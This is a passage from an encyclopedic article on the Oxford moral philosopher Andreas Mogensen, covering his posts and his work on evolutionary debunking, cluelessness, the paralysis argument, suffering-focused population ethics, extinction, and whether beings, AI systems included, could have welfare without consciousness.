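# Andreas Mogensen: career and philosophical work

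## Education, Oxford posts and the doctoral work on evolution and ethics

Andreas Mogensen is a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford. In his early work, he asked whether the evolutionary origins of moral beliefs give us reason to distrust them. He then turned to duties towards people in the far future, partly in joint papers with William MacAskill and David Thorstad, and more recently to whether AI systems could matter morally. He has also written on this last topic with Bradford Saad, Patrick Butlin and Leonard Dung.

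He came to the subject slightly by accident. He told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, that as a first-year undergraduate he read Peter Singer's "All Animals Are Equal", which argues that human interests do not matter more than those of other animals. Mogensen was persuaded, and found it remarkable that rigorous reasoning could have such radical practical consequences. Singer's topic was moral standing, also called moral status. An individual has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. In recent papers, Mogensen asks whether an individual can have moral standing without phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience.

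### Posts

Mogensen took a BA in philosophy at Cambridge (2005–08). He then completed two graduate degrees at Oxford, the BPhil (2008–10) and a doctorate, the DPhil (2010–14), which Krister Bykvist and John Hawthorne supervised. He spent part of 2012 as a visiting scholar at Duke University.

From 2010 to 2015 he was also a Fellow by Examination at All Souls, an Oxford college with no undergraduates. Candidates compete for this fellowship in written exams, and the few who win are free to study and do research. According to All Souls College's *Andreas Mogensen* page, he ran a seminar there on new papers in moral philosophy. He also wrote a commissioned paper on whether measures of the burden of disease should give more weight to a year of life at some ages than at others.

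In 2015 he moved to Jesus College, Oxford, as a tutorial fellow. Tutorial fellows teach the college's undergraduates in very small groups and usually also hold a university post. Mogensen's was an associate professorship, which he held until 2021. According to the University of Oxford's *Andreas Mogensen* page, he became senior research fellow and assistant director for philosophy at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in 2019.

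The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists. It said its purpose was to work on unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, impartially understood, and to get other academics interested in them. It closed at the end of July 2025.

His present title is less clear. In May 2026 the University of Oxford still listed the GPI post on its faculty page, ten months after the institute closed. 80,000 Hours introduced him in December 2025 as "a senior researcher at Oxford University", and Sentio's *AI & Willing Servitude*, an undated notice for a talk in London, lists his affiliation only as "Oxford University". These sources document that he remained affiliated with Oxford, but none names a post that replaced the one at GPI.

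### A "half-hearted nonconsequentialist"

Mogensen accepts neither consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, nor utilitarianism, the version that counts only welfare (how well or badly lives go). Many of the people who work on GPI's questions lean towards one or the other. He explained why he accepts neither in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours about whether effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most effective ways of helping others, should appeal to people who are not consequentialists.

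His main reason is a set of intuitions about particular cases. In the transplant case, which he credits to Judith Thomson, five patients will die of organ failure unless someone kills a healthy young man and gives them his organs. If the killing has no further bad effects, utilitarianism implies that it is right, but intuitively it is wrong because it infringes the man's right not to be killed. Mogensen prefers the view of W. D. Ross, who denied that any single property makes acts right. On this view, promoting the good is one source of moral reasons, and others include keeping promises and respecting rights. Mogensen is much less attracted to Kant's ethics. Kant's test is that one must be able to will one's principle as a universal law. On one natural reading, this would make it wrong to aim to give more than the average person to charity, since not everybody can do so.

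Because this view still gives independent weight to promoting the good, Mogensen ends up close to consequentialists in practice, and says that he may be a "half-hearted nonconsequentialist". In 2010 he was among the first to join Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which does not assume utilitarianism, had convinced him that people owe a great deal to those in severe poverty. A ban on killing one person to save five also has little bearing on where to send a donation. But he resists the unqualified slogan of doing as much good as possible, because only a consequentialist can accept it.

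Mogensen is less settled on how to add up small benefits. T. M. Scanlon imagined a man, Jones, trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would cut off the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people feel that one ought to rescue Jones however large the audience. Mogensen feels this strongly but is not sure he accepts it, because the principle behind it is hard to apply to risk. Building stadiums predictably kills some workers, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes football impermissible. Johann Frick answers by discounting each person's claim by that person's own chance of being harmed, so that no single worker's claim is very strong in advance. Mogensen once thought some view of this kind could work, but a conversation with the philosopher Joe Horton left him doubtful.

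Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a priority in deciding what to do now. The acts with the best outcomes may well be the ones that most improve the far future, and a consequentialist can infer from this that we are obliged to perform them. Mogensen is more sceptical of that inference from value to duty, partly because he doubts that anyone has a duty to create happy people just so that there will be more welfare. He agrees that it is better to create someone who would live well to 80 than a different person who would live well but die at 30, but he is inclined to say, as most of his colleagues would not, that creating the second person instead is not wrong.

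### Can evolution discredit a moral belief?

The transplant and television station objections to utilitarianism are only as good as the intuitions they rest on. Mogensen's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (2014), concerned one reason to distrust those intuitions. Evolutionary debunking arguments are arguments that the evolutionary origin of a moral belief undermines its justification. Mogensen explained this using the idea of a defeater, which is a reason to withhold a belief that one would otherwise be justified in holding. Someone who learns that a forger supplied the evidence for a hypothesis has a defeater, even though the hypothesis may still be true.

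Take the belief that it is right to help one's own kin. The usual argument against it runs roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured a disposition to believe that it is right to help one's kin.
2. Selection would have favoured that disposition whether or not the belief is true, because helping relatives spreads one's genes either way.
3. If the process that favoured a belief was indifferent to its truth, then learning this gives one a reason to give the belief up.
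4. So anyone who learns of the belief's evolutionary origin has a reason to give it up.

The argument does not apply to perceptual beliefs, since an ancestor who was wrong about where the trees were would have fared badly. Mogensen disputes step 3. Writers on the subject seldom say which general principle about justified belief supports it, and he thinks the candidate principles fail.

An argument that debunks moral beliefs could rely on Ockham's razor, the principle that we should believe only in what the best explanation of our experience requires. If evolution explains our moral beliefs without mentioning moral facts, then we should not believe in those facts. The argument could instead rely on a sensitivity principle, on which we should give up any belief that we would still hold if it were false. But both principles also count against reasonable beliefs outside morality, so relying on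 them doesn't show a problem specific to moral beliefs. For example, the sensitivity principle would forbid us to believe that we are not brains in vats being fed a perfect simulation, because we would still believe this if we were.

Mogensen identifies a second flaw, which he also set out in a 2015 article in the journal *Analysis*. Biologists distinguish the causes of a trait within an organism's lifetime from the causes of its spread over evolutionary time. He imagines an insect that turns green by eating moss when young and survives because green is good camouflage. Moss makes each insect green, but it does not explain why being green was an advantage. In the same way, moral facts might help to explain why a person comes to hold a moral belief even if they had nothing to do with why such beliefs were useful to our ancestors. Philosophers still disagree about whether moral facts do this.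 Gilbert Harman asked in 1977 whether the wrongness of setting fire to a cat is any part of why an onlooker believes it wrong. The insect example shows only that the evolutionary explanation leaves this question open.

Sharon Street's version, which needs a different answer, targets moral realism, the view that moral facts do not depend on our attitudes. She argues that if realism is true and selection shaped our moral beliefs without regard to the facts, those beliefs could match the facts only by an extraordinary coincidence. Mogensen replies that a realist can accept such a coincidence. He argues by analogy with the fine-tuning problem in cosmology, the puzzle of why the physical constants fall within the narrow range that permits life. By his own account, he began as an error theorist, who thinks that all moral claims are false. He then became a realist, and later a non-cognitivist, who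 thinks that moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs. By 2022 he was a realist again, and held that moral facts cannot be studied empirically.

The discussion so far favours moral beliefs, but Mogensen thinks that another debunking argument, based on ancestry, succeeds. Whales have horizontal tail flukes where fish have vertical fins, although the horizontal shape is no better for swimming. The difference arose because whales descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down, and selection modified that existing movement. Human morality may likewise owe some of its features to ancestry. Darwin wrote that if people grew up under the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". His Victorian reviewers were appalled, and Mogensen thinks they had noticed the real problem, which later writers mention only in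 passing.

Mogensen compares the worry that a belief depends on an accident of descent to the unease people feel on realising that they would hold different views had they grown up with other parents or in another culture. He calls this unease contingency anxiety and attributes whatever force it has to disagreement. People with different starting points have different intuitions, and nobody may treat their own as privileged just because they are theirs. The argument therefore depends on a disputed claim about how far disagreement should reduce one's confidence. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to keep a belief when equally thoughtful people reject it can also keep it when creatures that evolved differently, such as the bees, would reject it.

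An obvious difficulty for an account based on disagreement is that intelligent bees do not exist to disagree with us. In *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2016), Mogensen concedes that some cases of this anxiety seem to involve no disagreement, and that if disagreement is the source of the anxiety, the discovery about one's background may seem irrelevant. He argues that his account can accommodate both points. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), Kahane gives a more general reply to debunkers, pointing out that their arguments presuppose objective moral truth. If what is right depended on the judge's attitudes, a human and a bee could both be correct, and neither would have reason to worry about the other's view. Mogensen cannot use this reply now that he is a realist.

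### Debunking and utilitarianism

Singer and others have used debunking selectively. They argue that natural selection readily explains loyalty to kin but not belief in utilitarianism, which demands so much for strangers that acting on it would have burdened any ancestor. Debunking its rivals should therefore make utilitarianism more credible. Guy Kahane objected that utilitarians need a view of what welfare is, and that few beliefs have a plainer evolutionary explanation than the belief that pain is bad. If that belief is debunked too, he argued, the instruction to maximise welfare has no content.

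In *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) argue that debunking lowers confidence in a moral theory but never eliminates it, because it would be rash to be certain that a debunking argument is sound. They therefore consider how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, and adopt the rule of maximising expected choice-worthiness. Under this rule, one scores each option by each theory, multiplies each score by one's confidence in that theory, and adds up the results.

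In one example, a villain will electrocute two people unless you electrocute a third. Under utilitarianism, electrocuting the third person scores 25 and refusing scores 5. Under a theory of rights, the scores are reversed. If pain does not matter, both options score 15 under both theories.

| Confidence in utilitarianism | Confidence that pain is bad | Electrocute | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% | 11.04 | 18.96 |
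| 70% | 99% | 18.96 | 11.04 |
| 70% | 30% | 16.2 | 13.8 |

Debunking the theory of rights (moving from the first row to the second) changes what one should do, but debunking the badness of pain (moving from the second row to the third) does not. If *u* is one's confidence in utilitarianism and *p* is one's confidence that pain is bad, electrocution leads by 20*p*(2*u* − 1). Lowering *p* shrinks the lead but cannot change its sign, because if pain is neither good nor bad, neither option is better than the other.

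The result is weaker where rights forbid even harmless acts. If electrocuting someone without consent violates their rights whether or not it hurts, the theory of rights still prefers refusal, by 20 to 10, even if pain is neither good nor bad. With 70% confidence in utilitarianism and 30% confidence that pain is bad, electrocution still scores slightly higher than refusal. If confidence that pain is bad falls to 10%, refusal scores higher, by 15.95 to 14.05. Mogensen and MacAskill accept this, but reply that many disputes between utilitarians and their opponents are about how to weigh harms and benefits, and that the difficulty does not arise in those disputes.

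They also consider the objection that utilitarianism is only a reasoned extension of an evolved concern for kin and neighbours, and so is undermined along with the other theories. They reply that this may be true, but that rival theories stay closer to the evolved judgements and should lose more credibility. This is the least secure step, since they present it as plausible without showing how much credibility each theory would lose.

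The whole paper is also conditional on a kind of argument that Mogensen thinks is unsound. It starts from the familiar premise that selection does not track moral truth, and it cites his own articles among the objections that should stop anyone from being sure of such arguments. A reader who finds these arguments more convincing than he does has a reason to move towards utilitarianism and to trust the verdict in the transplant case less.

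## Uncertainty, the far future and the weight of suffering

### Cluelessness and the choice of a charity

Anyone who gives weight to promoting the good, as Mogensen does, needs a way to tell which acts promote it. Long-run effects make this hard. Mogensen retells a story in which Johann Kühberger, later director of music at Passau cathedral, saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Less dramatic acts also have consequences that continue for centuries. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for being unable to say which of two acts has the better consequences overall, because their indirect effects are vast and unforeseeable.

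In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Mogensen argues that the evidence often supports no precise probability for an act's possible outcomes. This is a problem for the decision theory that tells us to multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results to get the act's expected value, and pick the act with the highest total. His example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves young children's lives by paying for bed nets. This may increase the population, or it may reduce it, since parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Studies of the net effect disagree. A larger population might strain the environment, or it might speed up invention. Any of these changes could slightly alter the risk of human extinction, and so many future lives are at stake that even a tiny change in that risk could matter more than all the donation's other effects.

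Mogensen therefore represents the donor's state of mind by a set of probability functions. Each function assigns a precise probability to every possibility, and the set reflects how unsettled the evidence is. He then considers the maximality rule, under which an option is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the set.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. A donor can give a fixed sum either to bed nets or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children. In the short run, the nets do 10 units of good and the wish does 1. In the long run, the wish makes no difference, while the nets make the future either 1,000 units better or 1,000 units worse. The donor's set contains three probability functions, which assign the better future probabilities that differ by a percentage point or two.

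| Chance that the nets improve the long run | Expected value of nets | Expected value of wish |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 30 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 |
| 49% | −10 | 1 |

Neither charity does better on every row, so the rule permits either. The nets would be obligatory only if every function put the chance of improvement above 49.55%. Effective altruists rank the nets far above the wish because saving a life is better than granting a treat. In this example, that ranking holds only if the donor can rule out that the nets are very slightly more likely to do long-run harm than good.

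One known defect of the maximality rule is that it can allow someone to turn down a sure gain. Adam Elga imagined two bets on the same proposition, offered one after the other. The first pays $15 if the proposition is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second reverses these payoffs. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, but if the bettor's probabilities for the proposition range from, for example, 10% to 90%, the rule allows the bettor to refuse each in turn. A stricter rule that judges every option by its lowest expected value across the set of probabilities can avoid this result, but it requires everyone to act as a pessimist.

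Another alternative, the liberal rule, permits only options that are best on at least one function. It agrees with maximality when there are just two options but can forbid the wish when there are more. If a function ranks bed nets lower because they increase the population, family planning may do better on that function than either charity, in which case the wish is never best. Mogensen replies that this requires a family planning programme with well-supported benefits and no comparable side effects, and he is not sure that one exists. He also doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future would escape the problem, because nobody can observe whether they work.

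The least secure step is the claim that a reasonable donor's set must be wide enough to include a function on which the wish comes out better. Mogensen admits that he cannot prove this. Under one proposed principle, the set would cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open, but James Joyce found a counterexample. Suppose a coin of unknown bias comes from an urn in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. The coin's chance of landing heads could be almost anything, yet one should be exactly 50% confident that it will. Without an agreed principle, Mogensen relies on the intuition that the evidence about bed nets is very unclear. He is inclined to think the usual effective altruist rankings are correct, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them while properly accounting for both the far future and our ignorance of it.

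### Deciding without knowing

Mogensen looked for other ways to decide with the philosopher David Thorstad. Their paper *Tough enough?* (2022) assesses robust satisficing, a rule for choosing under deep uncertainty. The rule recommends the option that does acceptably well across the widest range of plausible scenarios, even if another option might do better in some of them. They study it alongside Robust Decision Making, a set of planning tools developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, according to Mogensen's page on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers.

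The rule's recommendation depends on which results count as acceptable. If the scenarios are the three rows of the table, a standard of anything above zero means the wish passes in all three and the nets in only two. With a standard of 5 units, the nets pass in two and the wish in none. Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that preferring the option that succeeds in more scenarios may implicitly treat the scenarios as about equally likely, although deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out such probabilities. They also find it unclear why one should settle for good enough rather than look for the best option by a standard that rewards robustness.

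*Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020), also with Thorstad, concerns everyday decisions. It distinguishes a rational choice from a rational way of reaching one. Nobody could finish tracing the effects of each errand over the next thousand years, so it can be rational to use a simple procedure that ignores those effects. This explains how people can reasonably make everyday decisions, but it is less helpful to a foundation that aims to improve the far future, because we usually trust a rule of thumb for its past success and no rule has been tested over centuries.

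### The Paralysis Argument

James Lenman presented cluelessness as a problem for consequentialists. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that it is a worse problem for non-consequentialists. Their argument has four premises.

1. Almost everything we do changes who later comes to harm and who benefits, on a scale that dwarfs the foreseeable effects.
2. We have no more reason to expect these harms if we act than if we stay still, and the same is true of the benefits.
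3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm, and stronger than reasons to confer an equal benefit.
4. Reasons to confer a benefit are not stronger, or not by nearly as much, than reasons to let one come about.

It follows that we should act so that as many of the long-run effects of our behaviour as possible are ones we merely allow. In practice, this seems to mean doing as little as we can.

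The first premise relies on how easily small events can change who is born. A drive to buy milk delays other cars by moments. If one of the other drivers conceives a child that day, the delay probably changes which sperm fertilises the egg. That child would not otherwise have existed, so everything the child does, including causing or preventing road accidents, traces back to the drive. The third premise is a standard non-consequentialist view that explains why most people think it wrong to drive over one person on a narrow track to reach five who are drowning.

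To illustrate how the premises combine, suppose that a harm one does counts for −2, a harm one allows counts for −1, and a benefit counts for +1 either way. These weights are invented. Suppose also that 1,000 harms and 1,000 benefits will follow whether one drives or stays at home. Driving scores −1,000, because one does the harms, and staying at home scores 0, because one only allows them. The benefit of buying a pint of milk is too small to make up the difference. Saving a child doesn't make it up either, because a rescue has enormous long-run effects of its own.

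MacAskill and Mogensen treat paralysis as an absurd conclusion and ask which premise to reject. Lenman's view that unforeseeable effects are morally irrelevant would block the argument at the start. They reply that "unforeseeable" cannot mean "below some fixed probability", because even if a risk of killing one person is just small enough to ignore, an equal risk of killing a million is not.

Another possible reply is that we do not do harm when the harm results from someone else's free choice. But an arms dealer who sells to a murderous dictator cannot use that excuse, even if a competitor would otherwise make the sale.

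Critics can also question whether sitting still counts as merely allowing things to happen. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until they suffocate, you have killed them. MacAskill and Mogensen are not sure why this case differs from ordinary inaction, so they are not fully confident that the argument supports sitting still. If it doesn't, they think it probably supports something almost as bad, such as never planning anything.

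The most promising objection is that the drive for milk is no more likely to harm any particular person than to help them, so nobody can complain about it in advance. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the case of a town that buys an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever this saves more people on board. They think it would be wrong to use the ambulance, even though every resident may be safer overall.

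Unruh (2023) defends the objection in *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences*. On the view she explores, doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when the behaviour does not raise anyone's prior risk of harm. This would make driving permissible again, but it also appears to permit the act in the ambulance case. The dispute therefore depends largely on how firm one's intuition about that case is, and it is much less familiar than the case of driving over someone on a track.

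MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to keep the premises and change how we live. Their argument sets small, foreseeable benefits against huge long-run harms. If an act aims to improve the far future, such as by making an engineered pandemic less likely, there are long-run considerations on both sides and the act may be permissible. But this defence covers only acts with that aim, so nearly everything a person does would have to aim at improving the far future. Non-consequentialists who accept this can no longer object that consequentialism is too demanding. MacAskill and Mogensen are willing to give up that objection because they never found it convincing.

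This solution is hard to combine with *Maximal cluelessness*. To escape paralysis, a person must be able to expect a long-term project to do enough good to outweigh its unforeseeable harms, and in that paper Mogensen doubts that we have good evidence for such expectations.

Mogensen returns to the subject of moral demands in *Moral Demands and the Far Future* (2021), where he argues that utilitarianism seems to require the rich to improve the long-term future, and that this duty would override any duty to the present poor. Philosophers have usually assumed that utilitarianism requires the rich to give most of their money to people now in extreme poverty. On Mogensen's account, the beneficiaries of the sacrifice may be far better off than anyone alive today, so the usual picture of the well-off giving to the badly off no longer fits.

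How much a generation can do for the future depends partly on when it lives. MacAskill has argued that our era is very unlikely to be an unusually influential one. In a 2023 reply, Mogensen objects that MacAskill's definition of an influential time is ambiguous in important ways, and criticises both of MacAskill's arguments.

### Can happiness make up for torture?

All of this assumes a way to compare possible futures. The best-known puzzle about such comparisons is Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with wonderful lives there is a better, much larger one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. Adding up welfare leads to this result because enough tiny positive numbers exceed any fixed total. The same arithmetic applied to suffering leads to the reverse repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people in constant agony there is a worse one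 made up of a vast number of people whose lives are only just not worth living. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Mogensen imagined such people living in a stupor and occasionally hearing a slightly irritating buzz.

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) argues from two premises. The first denies the reverse repugnant conclusion by holding that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of barely bad ones. The second, which he calls "always outweighable", holds that adding good lives makes the world worse if enough bad lives come with them, however good the good lives are and however mild the bad ones.

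He also makes three structural assumptions. The first is that any two populations are comparable. The second is that if population A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The third, known as separability, is that people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to which option is better.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number *k* of barely bad lives. Then, by repeating the comparison, two tortured lives would be no worse than 2*k* barely bad lives, and *m* tortured lives no worse than *m* × *k*. But according to the first premise, some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of barely bad ones. So even one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives.

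Now add as many blissful lives to the world as you like. By the second premise, there is some number of barely bad lives that would make this addition a change for the worse. Replace those barely bad lives with a single tortured life, and the outcome is worse still. Writing *X* for the existing population, *Y* for the blissful newcomers and > for "is better than":

*X* > *X* + *Y* + *n* barely bad lives > *X* + *Y* + one tortured life

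So adding nobody would be better than adding any number of blissful lives along with one tortured life. Mogensen calls this view lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, a name he takes from Toby Ord. Despite the name, the view covers only which outcomes are better, not how people should act.

Mogensen does not claim that the view is true, and he thinks it has little intuitive support of its own. Some writers find support for it in Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a splendid city whose happiness depends on the misery of one locked-up child. A few citizens walk away when they find out. Mogensen suggests that readers sympathise with them because the city uses the child, which is wrong whether or not happiness can outweigh suffering. If the child lived in a distant country and could be helped only by destroying Omelas, Mogensen would no longer feel that the child's misery was too much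 to accept for the sake of the city's happiness.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* objects that the child's misery, though horrific, is mild compared with the worst possible suffering, so a defender of the view could set the threshold much lower. It adds that destroying a city may be bad for reasons unrelated to whether happiness outweighs suffering. Both points weaken the example as a test of the view, but neither gives a reason to accept it.

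The argument therefore depends on how far we can trust our intuitions about its premises. John Broome and Michael Huemer argue that intuitions about the repugnant conclusion are unreliable because nobody can grasp the large numbers involved. Mogensen explains why he finds their case unconvincing in *Against Large Number Scepticism* (2022).

*Population ethical intuitions* (2022), which he wrote with Lucius Caviola, David Althaus and Geoffrey Goodwin, reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who judged imaginary populations that differed in size and happiness. They thought that a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good on balance. This gives suffering extra weight, but far less than Mogensen's result, on which no ratio of happy to unhappy people is high enough. Participants also cared about average as well as total welfare. Some even preferred to add suffering people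 to a world whose existing members were worse off, because this raised the average. That preference violates separability, since it depends on how well off the existing people are. Participants gave more weight to total welfare when prompted to reflect.

### The rival argument

Mogensen gave 80,000 Hours an argument that the "always outweighable" principle is false. It rejects the original repugnant conclusion, so that some number of wonderful lives is better than any number of barely good ones. It also assumes that enough barely good lives can make up for any number of barely bad ones. Any number of barely bad lives can then be added alongside enough barely good lives that the whole addition does not make the world worse. Replacing the barely good lives with the wonderful ones is an improvement. Given some more technical assumptions, the wonderful lives therefore outweigh the barely bad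 ones, however many there are.

Anyone who rejects both repugnant conclusions and accepts that barely good lives can offset barely bad ones must give up a premise of *The weight of suffering*. Mogensen describes a theory that fits this position. It scores each life on two scales, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and the other for lesser goods and bads. In its simplest form, the second scale only breaks ties on the first. Giving up the premise blocks the proof, but it does not show that happiness can outweigh torture, because the rival argument concerns only barely bad lives.

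The disputed principle affects how we judge the world as it is. US farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, typically killing them at four to eight weeks old. Mogensen thinks that if these chickens' lives are not worth living, they may fall only just short of being so. The principle implies that enough lives like these outweigh all human happiness, but if it is false, the best human lives may outweigh any number of them. He told 80,000 Hours that we should be a little suspicious of the idea that the best human lives could do this, because it is so convenient for us.

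### Would human extinction be bad?

If no amount of happiness can make up for one tortured life, and some future lives will almost certainly be that bad, it seems better for there to be no future lives at all. Mogensen regards this as the view's greatest drawback. One could avoid it by holding that happiness fails to make up only for suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. One could also say that we have reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on which outcome is best.

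Denying that all populations are comparable helps less. The proof then shows only that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any amount of happiness. But on one estimate Mogensen cites, the expected number of future people is 10<sup>28</sup>. The expected number of tortured lives would stay below ten billion only if each person's chance of such a life were less than one in a billion billion. So someone who wants to keep the common view that extinction would be terrible does better to accept the reverse repugnant conclusion or reject "always outweighable".

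The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that the view about torture does not by itself make extinction desirable. The view concerns only how tortured lives weigh against good ones, so someone who holds it can also count killing or frustrated preferences as serious evils. The Center adds that humanity might abolish suffering, or that sentient life might evolve again after an extinction and fare worse. It also questions whether extinction would be bad if it happened because people chose not to have children. This last point is the most direct challenge to Mogensen, because his paper uses the badness of extinction as a reason to reject the premises but does little to show that extinction would be bad.

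He has criticised other arguments that make extinction look better. One concludes that extinction is desirable because adding miserable lives makes the world worse while adding happy lives does not make it better. In a summary on PhilPeople, Mogensen says this inference rests on a misunderstanding of the sense in which adding happy lives is neutral. Another paper presents objections to the argument that we should care less about preventing extinction because humanity's survival is itself risky and we should be especially cautious on behalf of future people.

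Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that he thinks human extinction would probably be very bad, though these arguments should make us somewhat less sure of that. Humans might stop farming animals intensively, much as they came to prohibit slavery almost everywhere. Concern for animals supports at most voluntary extinction, because an asteroid strike would also kill a large share of wild animals, and an AI system that wiped out humanity might well destroy the rest of life on Earth.

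## Welfare and moral standing without consciousness

Mogensen's arguments about suffering and extinction concern welfare subjects, individuals whose lives can go better or worse for them. On a view he associates with Singer, only sentient beings, those that can have experiences that feel good or bad, are welfare subjects. Since 2024 Mogensen has challenged the link between feeling and moral standing, arguing that something might be a welfare subject without being conscious, and that something might have moral standing without being a welfare subject.

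### Desire with and without emotion

In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) starts from an argument that Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford had already made in similar forms.

1. Anything that can be benefited or harmed has moral standing.
2. Satisfying a being's desires benefits it.
3. A being could have desires without being conscious.
4. So a being could have moral standing without being conscious.

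The second premise comes from the desire-fulfilment theory, on which a life goes better to the extent that the individual's desires are satisfied. The argument also works if satisfied desire is only one of several things that make a life go well. Everyday experience gives the third premise some support. Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that he wants his wife to be happy, and that he goes on wanting this even when the desire is not part of his conscious experience.

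Many philosophers define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to move one to act. This definition doesn't mention experience, so it could apply to companies, which pursue goals based on what they take the market to be like. Some philosophers argue that companies literally have beliefs and desires. On this definition, Samsung could be a welfare subject. Mogensen finds that hard to believe and points out that "[w]e do not feel sympathy for Samsung."

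The definition also gives odd results for people. Someone with a long, boring meeting ahead may say, "I don't want to go, but I have to." If desire is just motivation, this makes no sense. If they go voluntarily, going must be what they most want, and it must do them some good. Intuitively, though, they give up something they want for the sake of a duty. Following L. W. Sumner and Chris Heathwood, Mogensen concludes that "want" has a second sense, in which wanting something means having a positive affective state towards it, such as an emotion, or at least being disposed to have one. He thinks only desires of this kind make us better off when we satisfy them. Aversion likewise involves a negative affective state or a disposition to have one, which explains how a life can go badly and not merely lack good things.

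The simple argument relies on an ambiguity. The third premise is most plausible for mere motivation, and the second for desires backed by emotion. Reaching the conclusion requires showing that emotions or other affective states can occur without consciousness. Eden Lin thinks unconscious states of this kind can't back desires in the richer sense, because wanting something in that sense is partly a matter of feeling a certain way about it.

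### Unconscious emotion

We might say that someone has been angry with their sister for years, even though they haven't felt angry the whole time. This looks like a mostly unconscious emotion, but perhaps the person only has a disposition to become angry when the sister turns up. Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that he has some sympathy with this second explanation, and he sets such cases aside in his paper.

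He puts more weight on the case of a driver whose steering fails at 60 miles per hour. The driver attends only to stopping the car, and realises afterwards, from the fingernails dug into the wheel, how terrifying it was. A disposition can't explain this case, since the fear was there at the time. The fear was unconscious if we are conscious only of what we attend to, but that is controversial, and the driver may have felt the fear without noticing it.

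Mogensen also cites experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, who showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to see consciously, then gave them a lemon-lime drink. The faces did not change how participants said they felt, but the expression affected how much thirsty participants poured and drank. Critics suspect that the faces caused conscious feelings too faint or short-lived for participants to notice.

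All this evidence comes from people, who are conscious most of the time. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Mogensen for 80,000 Hours, objected that unconscious emotions might occur only in beings capable of consciousness. Mogensen answered that if emotions can occur outside conscious experience, it is unclear why they should require the capacity for it. Some philosophers argue that they do because a state can represent the world only if it is at least potentially conscious, but he doesn't find such views persuasive.

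This reply shifts the burden of proof without giving a positive reason to expect emotion in a being that is never conscious. A theory of emotion could give one. According to Jesse Prinz, emotions register changes in the body, such as a faster heartbeat, and so track things like danger and loss. Neither function seems to require experience. Mogensen thinks this theory has much to recommend it but doesn't rest his argument on it, because he expects few readers to be persuaded. Without such a theory, the experiments show at most that a conscious mind can have emotions it doesn't feel.

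Even if unconscious emotions exist, they might not matter morally. The reactions in the drink experiment hardly seem to affect anyone's welfare, though that may be because they are so weak. For a stronger case, Mogensen turns to Kagan's story about robots on a distant planet who make art and raise families but, according to our best science, have no experiences. A human scientist captures a small one and is about to cut it open when its mother rushes up, pleading and protesting angrily. Kagan thinks it would plainly be wrong to go on. He thinks the robots have moral standing because they are agents whose preferences about their own lives guide what they do.

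Mogensen agrees with Kagan that destroying the robots would be wrong, but doubts that their agency explains why. Companies are also agents in Kagan's sense, and breaking one up doesn't horrify us in the same way. Mogensen thinks we respond to the robots' emotions. He admits that we may not be able to form a coherent picture of a desperate mother who feels nothing, so he gives the intuition only a little weight. He concludes that we should give "at least modest credence" to the possibility of welfare without consciousness. He is much more confident that a satisfied desire benefits someone only if something like a positive emotion underlies the desire.

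These two claims have different practical effects. The first could extend moral concern to more animals. Nobody can be confident that flies are conscious. But when something resembling a predator repeatedly passes overhead, they move and hop more, and take tens of seconds to calm down. Flies given diazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, are more willing to explore open spaces. If these are signs of something like fear, flies might matter whether or not they feel anything.

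The second claim makes it harder for AI systems to qualify. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini use the thinner, motivational notion of desire. Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that, on their view, some agents built on language models already have beliefs and desires in this sense, so there is a decent case that these agents can be benefited and harmed. He thinks this is much less plausible if desires must involve emotion, particularly if emotion requires a body. He also has the intuition that an unconscious AI system's interests would count for little against those of conscious beings, but he is unsure whether to believe it.

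### Autonomy as a separate route

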